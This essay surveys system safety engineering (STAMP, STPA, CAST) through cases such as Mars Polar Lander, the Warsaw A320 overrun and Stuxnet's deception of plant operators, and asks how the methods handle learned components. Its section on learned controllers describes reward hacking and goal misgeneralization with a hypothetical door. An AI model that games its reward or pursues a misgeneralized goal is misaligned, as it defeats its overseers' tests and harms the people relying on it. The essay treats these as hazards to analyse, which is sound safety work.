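# How system safety engineering treats machine-learning misbehavior

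## How system safety engineering explains accidents

System safety engineering is the discipline of working out how a complex system, such as an aircraft, a chemical plant or a hospital device, could cause harm, and changing the system to prevent it. One influential school, led by Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), explains accidents as failures to keep a system within safe limits. On this account, an accident can happen even when every part works exactly as designed. Machine-learning systems test the account in a new way because their behavior comes from training rather than from instructions a programmer wrote, and some of them have competently pursued goals that nobody intended. Engineers may treat such misbehavior as another design hazard or as a separate kind of risk that needs its own methods. Which approach is right depends a good deal on what the engineering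 account assumes about machines.

### Accidents as chains of failures

Most safety analysis still rests on the older explanation, which treats an accident as a chain of events in which each failure directly causes the next. The brakes fail, so the car does not stop, so it hits the car in front. Leveson (2013), in *An STPA Primer*, dates the formal versions to the 1930s, when Heinrich drew accidents as a row of falling dominoes and emphasized the operator's error. In the 1970s, other writers added dominoes for supervisors and managers. In 1990, James Reason replaced the dominoes with slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice is a defense, each hole is a weak or missing part of it, and an accident occurs when the holes happen to line up.

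Two standard methods follow the same reasoning. In a fault tree, the analyst starts from the unwanted event and works down through the combinations of failures, joined by AND and OR, that could produce it. In failure modes and effects analysis, the analyst lists the ways each component can fail and follows the effects upward. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of a tank that bursts after moisture gets in and the metal corrodes and weakens. The operating pressure ruptures the tank, and fragments hit people nearby. The analyst can look for a remedy at each link, such as a metal that does not corrode or a shield around the tank. The analyst can also assign each link a probability and, if the links are independent, multiply the probabilities. For example, three independent defenses that each fail once in a hundred demands would all fail together once in a million.

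That arithmetic is valid only if the failures are independent. Leveson and Thomas describe an aircraft with lithium-ion batteries that the manufacturer estimated would vent once in 10 million flight hours. Two of them malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. A separate system should have cleared the smoke by opening a set of valves, but the battery malfunction that caused the smoke also shut down the unit that powered that system.

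Software poses a different problem because it does not wear out or fail at random. Given the same inputs, it does the same thing every time, so it can be perfectly reliable and meet every requirement but still be dangerous if the requirements call for dangerous behavior. The Handbook gives a harmless example. A car rental company in Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. When customers drove onto ferries and switched off their engines, the movement of the ferries triggered the device. The ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived. An analyst checking the cars part by part would not have found a failure.

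People do not fail at random either. At the University of Graz, the rudder pedals of a flight simulator kept breaking, although the same pedals held up in the real aircraft. The simulator's software left out the small dip of the nose that a pilot feels as an aircraft comes to a stop, and without that cue pilots braked longer and harder. The obvious component-level fixes, stronger pedals or retrained pilots, would have missed this cause. Organizational influences are even harder to fit into a chain of events. Leveson compares them to drunk driving, which causes some accidents even though it does not always lead to one and many accidents happen without it. Similarly, a cut in a maintenance budget does not cause any particular failure, but it can weaken several supposedly independent defenses at once.

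Leveson holds that the older methods suited the electromechanical systems of the 1960s, in which engineers could find most design errors by testing, leaving mostly random hardware failures. She keeps the chain of failures as a special case of her own model.

### Safety as a control problem

In the Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), safety is a property of the whole system and arises from the way its parts interact. For example, even if every aircraft is sound and every airline is well run, it is dangerous for all of them to land in Chicago at five in the afternoon. Air traffic stays safe because someone enforces a minimum distance between aircraft. Such a limit on the behavior of the whole system is called a safety constraint. In STAMP, an accident happens because the control over the system did not enforce its safety constraints, whether or not a component also broke.

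A controller is anything that issues commands to a process or to another controller: a person, an organization or a program. Engineers in Google's podcast episode *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein* explain the idea with a thermostat. The thermostat commands the boiler, the boiler heats the room, and the thermostat receives the room's temperature as feedback. STAMP distinguishes between a controller's process model and its control algorithm. The process model represents the state of the thing being controlled, here that the room is at 17 degrees. The control algorithm is the rule that turns the process model and the controller's goals into commands, here "fire the boiler below 20". If someone hangs a coat over the thermostat, the algorithm is still correct and the boiler still works, but the process model no longer matches the room. Leveson's lecture slides, *A Powerful New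 Approach to Safety Engineering*, attribute most accidents involving software or human operators to mismatches of this kind.

Controllers are arranged in levels, each controlling the one below. In civil aviation, a regulator sets rules for manufacturers and airlines, an airline directs its crews, a crew commands the autopilot, and the autopilot moves the control surfaces. Commands pass down the levels, and feedback passes up them as instrument readings, maintenance records and incident reports. This whole arrangement is called the control structure. "Control" is meant broadly and includes mechanical interlocks, maintenance procedures, insurance, the law and a company's culture. An arrow in a diagram of the control structure means that a command or report could pass through that channel, not that anyone obeys. Much of the analysis consists of asking how each channel might go wrong.

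Two more terms, loss and hazard, define what the control is meant to prevent. A loss is an outcome that people with a stake in the system find unacceptable, such as death, injury, a failed mission or a leak of private data. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss under worst-case outside conditions. Leveson and Thomas separate the two because designers can't control everything that contributes to a loss. For example, whether a release from a nuclear plant kills anyone depends on the wind and on how many people live nearby. The plant's engineers can't control the wind and may have had no say in how many people live there, but they have some control over the release. The release is therefore treated as a hazard within the system, and the wind and nearby population as part of its environment. The analyst decides where to draw the system's boundary, and the working rule is to include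 whatever the designers can at least partly control.

Under this rule, every hazard is by definition a matter of design. In a 2023 report, VTT, the Finnish research institute, defined a hazard as a state that designers can manage by eliminating it or controlling it in the design. Anyone who calls a piece of misbehavior a design hazard therefore still has to show that the designers had some way to keep the system out of that state. Safety researchers also disagree about how far design can ensure safety. Surfing Complexity's *Safe by design?* (2020), a blog post by an admirer of Leveson, contrasts her view that the engineering design should ensure safety with the outlook of many people in resilience engineering, a neighboring field that gives more credit to the way operators adapt to events the design doesn't cover.

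A hazard in this sense is a condition that can last. *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Treynor Sloss, 2024) describes an outage that built up over weeks in 2021. Google runs a program that trims the computing quota of any internal service that consistently uses less than its share. The program received a usage figure for one critical service that was far too low, so it calculated a quota well below what the service needed. The system delayed the cut for several weeks so that someone could step in, but it didn't notify anyone. The cut went through and a significant outage followed. The program did what its designers intended with the figure it had. Google's engineers had those weeks to notice the state of their system and prevent the outage, much longer than if they had needed to catch the start of a chain of events.

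The cut was an unsafe control action, meaning a command that leads to a hazard in some context. Context matters because the same cut would have been harmless for an idle service. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025), which applies the method to the safeguards around an AI agent, follows the Handbook in listing four ways a command can be unsafe. A controller may fail to give a command that safety requires, give one that causes the hazard, give one at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or apply one for too long or too short a time.

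### The four steps of STPA on an automatic door

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is the method for applying this model before an accident. It is a paper-and-pencil exercise in four steps, and a sliding door at the entrance of a clinic can illustrate all of them.

The analyst first defines the purpose of the analysis. Suppose the clinic wants to avoid one loss, injury to a person. The hazard is then that the door closes on a person in the doorway. This counts as a hazard because it is a state of the whole system, it will hurt someone in a bad enough case (a frail visitor with a stick, for example), and the designers never want it to happen. "The sensor is broken" is not a suitable hazard, because it names one possible cause and draws attention away from the others. "The door is moving" is also unsuitable, because a door has to move. The analyst then reverses the hazard to get the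 safety constraint that the door must not close on a person in the doorway. The analyst can add a fallback in case that constraint is broken, which is that if the door touches someone, it must register the contact and back off. Neither constraint names a device, such as a light beam or a rubber edge. Leveson and Thomas advise against naming one this early, because it can keep designers from seeing a better one.

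The second step is to draw the control structure. The door and its motor are at the bottom. The door controller, a small computer, is above them. It sends two commands, "open" and "close", and receives the door's position and a signal from an overhead motion sensor. Its process model has two entries, where the door is and whether the doorway is empty. Its control algorithm opens the door when something moves nearby and closes it after three seconds without movement. The building manager is above the controller, sets the three-second delay, and gets a warning light when the equipment has a fault. An inspector is above the manager, reads the maintenance log, and can take the door out of service. Even this small drawing shows that the manager gets no feedback on how often the door brushes against people, and so has no reason to change the delay.

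In the third step the analyst takes each command and goes through the four ways in which it could be unsafe. For the door, these four all lead to the hazard:

| How the command is unsafe | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Withheld | The controller does not send "open" when a person steps into the path of the closing door. |
| Given | The controller sends "close" while a person is standing in the doorway. |
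| Mistimed | The controller sends "open" only after the moving door has reached the person. |
| Wrong duration | The controller keeps sending "close" after the door has touched the person. |

At this stage the analyst does not ask why the controller would do any of this, but each entry in the table already yields a requirement. For example, the controller must not send "close" while a person is standing in the doorway.

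The fourth step identifies loss scenarios, which explain what causes an unsafe control action or what keeps a safe one from being carried out properly. For example, the controller might command the door to close while a person is standing in the doorway. An elderly visitor stops on the threshold to look for her appointment letter and stands almost still. The sensor detects only motion, so after a moment its signal drops. The controller's process model now represents the doorway as empty, and three seconds later the controller sends "close". The door knocks her over. Every component met its specification, but the designers wrongly assumed that a doorway with no motion was empty. The repair is a sensor that detects a person who keeps still.

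Falzone and Treynor Sloss direct analysts to search for such stories systematically, in four places: the controller may behave incorrectly, its feedback may be wrong or missing, its command may never arrive, or the controlled process may itself misbehave. The visitor's fall is a case of wrong feedback. If the controller had sent "open" in time but a worn drive belt had slipped, the fault would lie in the controlled process, so the same analysis also covers ordinary component failures. Google's engineers report that feedback is the least well understood of the four in their own systems.

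### CAST: the same model after an accident

CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory) uses the model to work backwards from a loss that has happened. The investigator identifies the hazard and the constraint that did not hold, then determines what each controller in the structure commanded and why that command followed from its process model.

In September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw on a wet runway in a crosswind, could not stop in time and ran off the end. According to Thomas (2018), two people died and 51 suffered serious injuries. The hazard was that the aircraft did not slow down enough after landing. The pilots' process model was correct that the aircraft had landed, so they commanded reverse thrust. The software's process model was that the aircraft was still in the air, so the software blocked reverse thrust, which can bring down an aircraft in flight. The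 software relied on two signs of a landing, a load of at least 6.3 tons on each main landing gear strut and wheels turning at 72 knots or more. In the crosswind one side touched down before the other, and on the wet surface the wheels skimmed over the water without spinning up. The reversers stayed locked for nine seconds, by which time the aircraft was 1,525 meters down a 2,800-meter runway.

The pilots did the right thing and no part had broken, so an investigator using CAST looks further up the control structure, at whoever chose the 6.3-ton threshold and whoever approved it. Airbus later lowered the threshold to 2 tons. Mylius lists CAST studies of the Boeing 737 MAX, the Fukushima nuclear disaster and the 2008 financial crisis, and notes that an organization that has already done an STPA can reuse its control structure when something goes wrong. CAST is easier than STPA in one respect,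 because the investigator knows which path led to the loss and can check it against records, while the STPA analyst has to imagine paths that nobody has yet seen.

### Evidence and criticism

Leveson says in her own slides that STPA did better than the older methods in all of the hundreds of comparisons made, and that it cost orders of magnitude less wherever anyone measured the cost. The Handbook adds that in some comparisons the organizers hid a real accident from the analysts, and only those using STPA found its cause. Hiding the accident is a good test, but a record without one exception is harder to interpret, since it may partly reflect which comparisons people choose to run and publish.

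The most quoted industrial result comes from a pilot at Google. According to Mylius, two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in a running system and concluded that an analysis done at the outset "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". The effort is modest and easy to believe, but the benefit is a judgment in hindsight about outages that might not have happened, and Thomas co-wrote both the Handbook and the 2021 account that Mylius draws on. The pilot also had no comparison with a second pair of engineers who spent the same months on the same system using a different method.

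Smaller exercises show how the method works and how much time it takes. In the Google podcast, Theo Klein describes a design for adding road closures to Google Maps, which its reviewers had already approved. The program compared each new file of closures with the previous file and added whatever was new. Klein asked the developers for an hour and a half, and in that time they found about three gaps. In one, a closure that the program tried and failed to add would not show up as new in the next comparison, so it would never reach the map, and drivers would arrive at a road closed for a parade. The program used the previous file as its process model, but after a failed addition that file no longer matched the map. *STPA for Program Management* (2025), a slide deck on an analysis of a program that curated training material on generative AI, reports about 50 hours of effort over four months for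 two facilitators and a program owner. It rates the result as accurate but not exhaustive.

Aviation regulators have run a more systematic trial, described in *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024). About 20 specialists from the US Federal Aviation Administration, its European and Brazilian counterparts, the United Nations' civil aviation body and NASA learned STPA in workshops and applied it to real systems that other teams had already put through the standard assessment. They were then shown the safety problems that had turned up in operation, which neither group had known about during its analysis. The participants reported finding real flaws that the standard teams had overlooked, and most believed STPA would have caught the automation and human-factors problems of the 737 MAX more reliably than current practice.

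The trial is much better evidence than a testimonial because the operational problems were held back until the end. But the findings are mainly the participants' own survey answers, and the conclusions include no tally of flaws per method and no count of false alarms. A fresh team that reviews a finished assessment may well find something whatever method it uses. Thomas is again the lead author, and by the report's own account the projects were limited in scope and none covered a full certification. The trial supports the claim that STPA finds flaws that standard methods miss, but it is much weaker evidence of how many it finds or what finding them costs.

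The most common objection to STPA is that it is qualitative and produces a list of scenarios without probabilities. Each scenario traces back to one or more losses, so a manager can rank the scenarios by how serious those losses are, as the Handbook suggests, but not by how likely each scenario is. This ranking is little help to a manager who can afford two repairs and has forty scenarios that all end in the same loss. Mylius replies that there is little data from which to calculate probabilities for severe events without precedent. Leveson criticizes probabilistic risk assessment itself, citing two evaluations, one from the 1980s and one from 2002, in which results varied by three to four orders of magnitude. Both replies give reasons to distrust precise probabilities, but neither helps the manager choose what to repair. Google's engineers rank scenarios by how many ways each can come about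 and by what it would cost to prevent. They acknowledge that this departs from the pure method, in which every unacceptable loss must be eliminated.

The results also depend on who does the analysis. Thomas and Van Houdt write that a team typically needs an experienced facilitator, a role that takes years of practice, and that success is limited without one. In *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*, Holthaus describes how hard it is to spread this experience. In a first class on control structures, seven engineers brought seven different systems, and the instructors struggled to learn enough about each one to give useful advice. The hardest thing to teach was how much detail to leave out. A later three-day workshop covered the whole method, and participants enjoyed it, but most did not go on to try STPA on their own systems. The four steps make an analyst's reasoning easier to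 check, since a colleague can look for empty cells in the table of commands, but they cannot reveal a loss that nobody thought of, or a scenario that depends on a fact about a component that nobody in the room knows.

### How a learned component gets its behavior

Someone wrote the rule in the clinic door's controller, but a learned component gets its behavior from training on data or rewards. Its developers set up a program with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a procedure that changes them a little at a time. In supervised learning, the procedure compares the program's output with a correct answer and adjusts the parameters to shrink the difference. In reinforcement learning, which has no list of correct answers, the program acts and the procedure computes a reward, a number that scores the result. The procedure then adjusts the parameters to make high-reward behavior more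 likely. Large language models typically go through both kinds of training. Training produces the component's rule without the developers choosing it, though they do choose the examples, the reward and, partly by default, the training distribution, which is the range of situations that come up in training and how often each one does.

Suppose the door's makers train its controller by giving it one point whenever a light beam across the doorway registers a passage. The edge of the door also breaks the beam each time it slides shut, so a controller that opens and closes the door all night in an empty entrance hall will collect many points. The training procedure worked as designed, but the measure was faulty. The controller is reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measure used in training or testing without doing what the measure was meant to capture.

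Even if human observers award the points without error, the door can learn the wrong goal if everyone who approaches it during training is a technician in a yellow vest. Opening for people and opening for yellow vests then earn the same reward, so nothing in training favors the first over the second. At the clinic, the door might open smoothly for a vest draped over a laundry cart and stay shut in front of a patient. This would be goal misgeneralization, which is the competent pursuit, in new conditions, of a goal that matched the intended one only during training. The door's competence distinguishes this from an ordinary malfunction. It tracks vests accurately and times its movements well, so a test with technicians in vests would find nothing wrong.

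Misalignment, the wider term, is a model's tendency to act against what its developers or users intend because of what it learned. A door that stays shut because its motor has burned out or its manager has set the wrong delay is not misaligned. Since misalignment is a tendency of the model and a hazard is a state of the whole system, one can exist without the other. The door that opens for vests is a nuisance if there is a handle beside it, but it becomes dangerous if it is the only way out in a fire.

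In STAMP's terms, the trained door controller still has a process model and a control algorithm, and an analyst can still write down that the door must not close on a person in the doorway. The difference appears in the fourth step of STPA, when an engineer tries to find out why the controller sent "close". The engineer could read the three-second rule in the original controller's program, but the trained controller's rule is spread across its parameters. STPA relies on five assumptions about a controller, which are easiest to see in Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft whose rules people wrote down.

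## A spacecraft lost without a broken part: Mars Polar Lander

Mars Polar Lander was a NASA spacecraft that left Earth in January 1999 to study the climate near the south pole of Mars. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) managed the project, and the contractor Lockheed Martin Astronautics built the lander and its software. On 3 December 1999 the lander turned to enter the atmosphere, which pointed its antenna away from Earth as planned, and nobody heard from it again. JPL appointed a review board, which spent the next three months working out why.

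### How the engines came to stop at 40 meters

Twelve small rocket engines slowed the last part of the descent. The software had to switch them off within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, because a lander still under thrust could tip over. Each of the three legs had a magnetic sensor that signaled when the foot touched the ground, and a signal from one leg was enough to stop the engines.

The legs unfolded at about 1,500 meters, while the lander still hung from its parachute. The jolt could move a sensor enough to produce a false touchdown signal. In ground tests, these signals typically lasted between 5 and 33 milliseconds. The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds. After two positive readings in a row, it stored the value "touchdown" for that leg, and no instruction reset it.

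About a minute later the radar detected a height of 40 meters, and from then on the software could act on a touchdown signal. It first checked for faulty sensors by looking for two positive readings at that moment. The vibration had died away long before, so the sensor passed. The software still had the earlier touchdown signal stored, so it shut down the engines. The lander would have fallen the rest of the way and hit the ground at about 22 meters per second instead of the planned 2.4.

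The software had a check for broken sensors. When engineers simulated a sensor that was stuck on, the software marked it as bad, ignored it and correctly stopped the engines on a signal from another leg. But the check missed a sensor that gave a false signal for a fraction of a second and then worked perfectly.

### How certain the investigators were

JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander and Deep Space 2 Missions* (2000) names the early shutdown as the probable cause and says there is "little doubt" about it. The board had no flight data to confirm this because the project had saved money by leaving out equipment that did not help the lander reach the surface, including a radio link for the descent.

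The evidence came from ground tests in which engineers twice unfolded the legs of a sister lander, meant for launch in 2001, in a chamber at simulated Martian temperatures. The false signals lasted 12, 26.5 and 7.3 milliseconds in the first run and 16, 12 and 25 milliseconds in the second. A signal longer than 20 milliseconds always covers two readings, so either run would have triggered a shutdown.

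The board still judged six other explanations plausible out of the 33 it considered, including a landing site too rough to survive and a heat shield pierced by a micrometeoroid. It called an explanation plausible if the evidence could not rule it out, however improbable it was. Two small probes that traveled with the lander were also lost, and the board found no probable cause. The ground tests show what the software would have done if the lander had reached 40 meters intact, but not that it got that far. The design was therefore certainly flawed, and the flaw very likely played a role in the loss of the lander.

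### The missing requirement and the tests that missed it

The project's system requirements called for the software to start reading the sensors before the lander entered the atmosphere, to keep the processor's load even. The same requirement said the software should not use the data until the lander was 12 meters above the surface, a height the project later raised to 40 meters. This clause was meant to guard against false early signals, but it did not mention them. Engineers left it out when they turned the system requirements into the software specification, so the programmers had no instruction to ignore the early readings.

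A test of the legs on 16 June 1997 had shown the false signal. Two weeks later the software team went through the touchdown code line by line, but the engineer responsible for the sensors was not there, and nobody in the room knew about the signal. The programmers then tested the code against the specification, so no test covered the missing clause. In June 1998 technicians unfolded the legs with the flight software running. That test could have exposed the flaw, but the sensors were miswired because of an error in a drawing, so no signal arrived. The technicians corrected the wiring and pushed up on the footpads to confirm the repair, but did not unfold the legs again.

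After the loss, a test of the 2001 lander revealed the flaw by accident. An engineer pressed a button that simulated touchdown, realized it was too early and let go, but the engines still shut down later in the test.

Another check nearly caught the problem. After Mars Climate Orbiter was lost in September 1999, JPL brought together more than 50 experts to draw a fault tree for Mars Polar Lander's landing. The tree included a premature touchdown signal, but Lockheed Martin's description of the software and its testing satisfied the experts. They had identified the right event, which counts against any simple claim that the older methods could not have identified the danger, but they had not worked out how working parts could produce it. Analysts look for such an explanation in the fourth step of STPA, though a team given the same reassuring description might have accepted it too.

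### The loss as a control problem

In STAMP's terms, the loss was the mission, and the hazard was a lander falling without thrust. The safety constraint was that the software must not stop the engines while the lander is above the ground. Leveson compares five losses from 1996 to 1999 in *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, and observes that the published part of the Mars Polar Lander specification contains nothing about what the software should not do. Industry standards often forbid such negative requirements, but the third step of STPA routinely produces them.

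*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) diagrams a case like this one as a single control loop. The legs vibrate as they unfold, and the controller receives a touchdown indication while the spacecraft is still in the air. Its process model then shows the spacecraft on the ground, so it issues the command that disables the thrusters. The control algorithm's rule of stopping the engines after landing was sound, but the process model was wrong about whether the lander had landed. The software also held a variable recording whether the lander had descended past 40 meters, and checking it before storing a touchdown would have been enough to prevent the error.

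The people higher in the control structure also had process models that did not match the lander. The programmers did not know that the legs produced false signals. The mechanical engineers knew, but the board thought they might not have known how the software would use the readings. A systems engineer who had heard of the signals might have relied on the 40-meter rule to deal with them. Each group understood its own part reasonably well, but no channel reliably carried test results between groups.

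JPL's oversight was too thin to make up for this. About ten JPL staff supervised the project, and the laboratory's line managers were barely involved. Much of Lockheed Martin's development staff worked 60 hours a week for long periods, a few worked 80, and many key technical areas each depended on one person. The project's own flight system manager chaired the subsystem reviews. When reviewers raised concerns, the project usually accepted Lockheed Martin's answer and closed them without an independent technical check.

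Lack of money explains part of this. JPL had to deliver the lander for about half the cost of Mars Pathfinder, an earlier mission that was already low-budget. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Faults NASA's Mars Missions*, an outside panel estimated that the failed Mars missions were underfunded by about 30%. Warwick reported for FlightGlobal that the panel also looked at three successful missions. Two had experienced managers and adequate margins. The third, Deep Space 1, began with neither, but JPL's senior managers stepped in, reduced its scope and delayed the launch. Most accident investigations make no such comparison, though this one covered too few missions to separate the effect of money from that of experience. The tight budget also helps explain why nobody noticed that the engineers had dropped this particular clause, but not why they dropped it.

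### Why "the software failed" is the wrong description

The board wrote that the software "was not properly implemented" and did not behave as intended. That is fair if the software is judged by the system requirements, because a reading taken at 1,500 meters contributed to the shutdown. But the software did comply with the specification the programmers had. It read the sensors at the required rate, checked them for faults when commanded, and reported a landing after two positive readings from a good sensor.

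Leveson goes further and writes that in almost all such accidents the software performed exactly as its designers intended. This is slightly too strong for the lander. Its software ran as written, but no designer intended it to store a false touchdown signal from a bouncing leg.

The wording matters because it suggests a remedy. Engineers protect a system against failing parts by adding spares, but a second computer running the same touchdown code would have stopped the engines too. The first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket ended in the same way in 1996, when the main and backup guidance computers shut themselves down on the same unexpected number, as their designers had specified. Leveson also objects to the entry "flight software fails to execute properly" in the board's list of possible causes, because it is about as uninformative as an entry for hardware that fails to operate properly.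 She is right about that entry, but the list also has a separate entry for premature engine shutdown, which explains the software's behavior precisely.

Her doubts about using fault trees on software also need qualifying, because a fault tree drawn up after the loss led the investigators to a second design error in the lander's code. If the radio receiver had failed during the descent, the routine for switching to the backup could not have worked.

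### Five assumptions behind the explanation

Investigators could trace the shutdown to a stored value, then to a missing clause, and then to the meetings where someone might have noticed the omission. To do this, they had to assume five things about the controller. Neither Leveson nor Thomas lists these assumptions. They are reconstructed here from this case and from how the method's texts describe controllers.

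1. People wrote the controller's behavior, so an investigator can trace it to a requirement or a design decision.
2. An analyst can tell the controller's process model apart from its control algorithm and inspect both.
3. Feedback may be missing, late or wrong, but the interests of the part that reports it do not shape it.
4. Behavior in tests predicts behavior in use under the stated conditions.
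5. Engineers can correct a flaw without changing unrelated behavior.

Leveson's view that software is "pure design" rests on traceability. On this view, every software error is a design error that someone made. Leveson and Thomas build traceability into the method by tagging each of a controller's responsibilities with the safety constraint it serves. Some evidence suggests that this is the right place to look. Leveson cites Robyn Lutz's study of 387 software errors found while testing the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. The potentially dangerous errors came mostly from gaps between the written requirements and what the system needed, and from misunderstandings about how the software connected to the rest of the spacecraft.

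Analysts look for causes separately in the controller's process model and its control algorithm. Thomas (2020), in an earlier *STPA Introduction*, gives them two sentences to complete: the controller "incorrectly believes X because", and its control algorithm "does not enforce Y because". An engineer could complete both for the lander by reading the code, where the touchdown logic used six named variables. Even there, the split was partly a matter of choice, since the missing reset could count as a badly updated process model or as a flaw in the rule. The choice made no practical difference because the code was readable and the repair was the same either way.

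The Handbook attributes faulty feedback to a failed sensor, a signal the designers left out or a signal that arrives late. The leg sensor fits this account because vibration made its reading wrong. Unlike a sensor, people who report to their managers often have a stake in what their managers decide. Leveson describes organizations that dismiss evidence of serious risk, which she calls a culture of denial. She treats this as a fault of culture and management, and recommends clearer responsibilities and easier ways to report a problem.

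The board's recommendation to "test as you fly, and fly as you test" makes sense only if the same conditions produce the same behavior. Here they did, and one early press of a button reproduced the flaw. Leveson puts limited trust in testing. Complex software has too many possible states to examine, and after an accident it is always easy to name the test that would have caught the error. A good record in another system doesn't help much either. The Ariane 5 reused software that had worked on the Ariane 4, but the new rocket built up horizontal speed five times faster, and the value no longer fitted in the space the programmers had given it. These objections all concern conditions that the testers left out, rather than a controller that behaves differently because it is being tested.

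The engineers of the 2001 lander fixed the flaw by adding one line, which reset the stored value to "no touchdown" on each pass through the code. Few repairs are that simple, and Leveson warns that software is easy to change but very hard to change correctly. According to the developers, the programmers of Mars Climate Orbiter put a new thruster equation into inherited code and left out a conversion factor of 4.45 that their predecessors had buried in the old equation. Leveson advises engineers to isolate critical functions, write down the reasons for each design decision and analyze every change for its effect on safety, which presupposes that they can find out what a change affects.

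### People who adapt and organizations that drift

Leveson already relaxes some of these assumptions for human controllers. The Handbook uses the same control loop for people, with a mental model in place of the process model and operating procedures or decision-making rules in place of the control algorithm. But nobody writes an operator's behavior the way they write code. Her 2012 book *Engineering a Safer World* describes operators who keep updating their mental models through experience and experiment, partly because the system they run no longer quite matches what its designers had in mind. They may depart from a procedure to save time, or because following it would be dangerous. So a crew's performance in its first month is a poor guide to what it will do two years later.

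Whole organizations change in a similar way. The book adopts Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen's idea that pressure to save money and effort moves an organization toward the edge of safe behavior. This happens in small steps, each of which looks reasonable to the people taking it. An analysis that was correct when a system entered service can therefore become wrong even if nobody changes the design.

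Two of the spacecraft losses that Leveson compares followed cuts in oversight. SOHO, a solar observatory run by NASA and the European Space Agency, had completed its two-year main mission when controllers lost contact with it in June 1998. NASA had gradually cut a full-time director's post to less than a tenth of one person's working hours. The operations team had rewritten its procedures, partly to cut costs, and recovering the spacecraft from two earlier emergencies had made the team overconfident about the next one. In the other case, the office in charge of the Titan rocket had halved its support for monitoring software development and testing since 1994, because the software seemed mature and had caused no trouble. In April 1999, an engineer's incorrect entry in a software file left a military satellite in a useless orbit.

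Because a hazard analysis can go out of date, Leveson recommends that engineers record the assumptions behind it, check at intervals whether they still hold, and audit how people actually run the system. The Handbook adds a chapter on leading indicators, which are early signs that risk is rising. These checks depend on people reporting in good faith, even if their reports arrive late or go to the wrong person. Leveson's accounts of the five spacecraft losses don't describe anyone who set out to deceive the people in control.

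## An attack analyzed as a loss of control: Stuxnet

In June 2010 a security company discovered Stuxnet, malicious software written to interfere with industrial machinery without its operators noticing. The likely target was a uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran. Leveson's school analyzes attacks like this with the same model it uses for accidents. If the model works for attackers, who have their own aims, that is the best argument that it can also cover a machine pursuing a goal nobody intended.

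### Safety and security as one problem

Safety engineers traditionally deal with unintended losses and security engineers with deliberate ones. Young and Leveson (2013), in *Systems thinking for safety and security*, proposed a single analysis for both. They look for the cause of a loss more in the system structure that left an opening than in the attacker who used it. Their extension of STPA, called STPA-Sec, keeps the four steps almost unchanged, though hazards are called "vulnerabilities". The only addition is in the search for loss scenarios, where the analyst also asks how someone could cause each one on purpose.

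Most security methods instead start from threats, such as possible attackers and their ways in. *Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (Yu et al., 2021) compared seven established methods and found that six start this way. Such methods work well against known threats but may overlook new ones.

In a 2020 book chapter, Leveson applies the combined analysis to an aircraft's automatic brakes. One unsafe control action is not applying the brakes after landing, which can happen if the controller's process model still shows the aircraft in the air. The model may be wrong because the wheels are skimming over a wet runway, as they did at Warsaw, or because an adversary is sending the controller a false wheel speed. Both causes lead to the same unsafe control action, and the aircraft fails to slow down.

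Leveson concludes that intent matters little for preventing losses. An explosion at a chemical plant does the same harm whether a worker misread a gauge or a saboteur falsified it. Her view is also practical, because designers rarely know who will attack their system but can usually work out what it must never do. Yu et al. compare this approach to reinforcing a castle's walls without asking who the enemy is.

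### What is known about the damage

The plant at Natanz enriched uranium in thousands of centrifuges, whose rotors spin very fast and break easily. Industrial controllers, small computers attached to the machinery, kept the centrifuges' speed and gas pressure within required limits while operators watched the readings on screens.

*W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011) describes Stuxnet's purpose as making industrial controllers work the way the attacker intended and hiding the changes from the operator. The altered controllers could push the centrifuges outside their limits while the screens showed normal readings. Stuxnet also turned off warnings that would have alerted operators to a change of speed.

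It is less certain how many centrifuges Stuxnet broke. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, report that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, more than a tenth of the largest number it had installed. Up to 10% broke in an ordinary year, but these losses came within a few months. Iran's president said that hostile software had caused problems in a limited number of centrifuges. Albright and colleagues call Stuxnet a reasonable explanation, but they could not rule out badly made parts. The plant's output of enriched uranium also rose during the same period.

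Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, is even more cautious, noting that there is no information on how many controllers the software infected and that the problems of 2009 could in theory have had a different cause. Analysts therefore know much more about what the attackers tried to do than about what they achieved. That is enough for a hazard analysis, which depends on how the loss could happen.

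### The constraint and the missing checks

In Leveson's account of Stuxnet, the loss was damage to the centrifuges, and the hazard was that they spun too fast. The safety constraint was that they must never exceed a maximum speed, and the unsafe control action was a command to speed up when they were already at that maximum. She suggests that the controller may have issued this command because its process model showed a lower speed than the real one, whether through an honest error or, in this case, deception. She recommends the same protection against both, such as an analog gauge or a mechanical limiter that prevents excess speed.

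The constraint is sound, but the explanation does not fit the attack very well. Falliere and colleagues report that the attackers reprogrammed the controllers, so they changed the control algorithm. It was the operators, one level up, whose process model no longer matched the centrifuges. A more accurate speed sensor for the controller would correct the unintentional error but would not stop a controller from following the attacker's rule. The limiter would help in both cases. Intent therefore does not change the constraint here, but it does affect which repairs will work.

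In *A Systems Theoretic Approach to the Security Threats in Cyber Physical Systems*, Nourian and Madnick carried out a full CAST analysis of Stuxnet. They traced the loops connecting operators, supervisory computers, controllers and sensors, and listed 35 weaknesses, most of them missing checks on commands or results. The plant's designers had assumed that the supervisory computers would always receive correct results, so they included no adequate way to confirm that a reading was genuine. Nourian and Madnick also widened the definition of a hazard to include safe but unwanted states, such as a centrifuge turning at a safe speed that no operator had requested.

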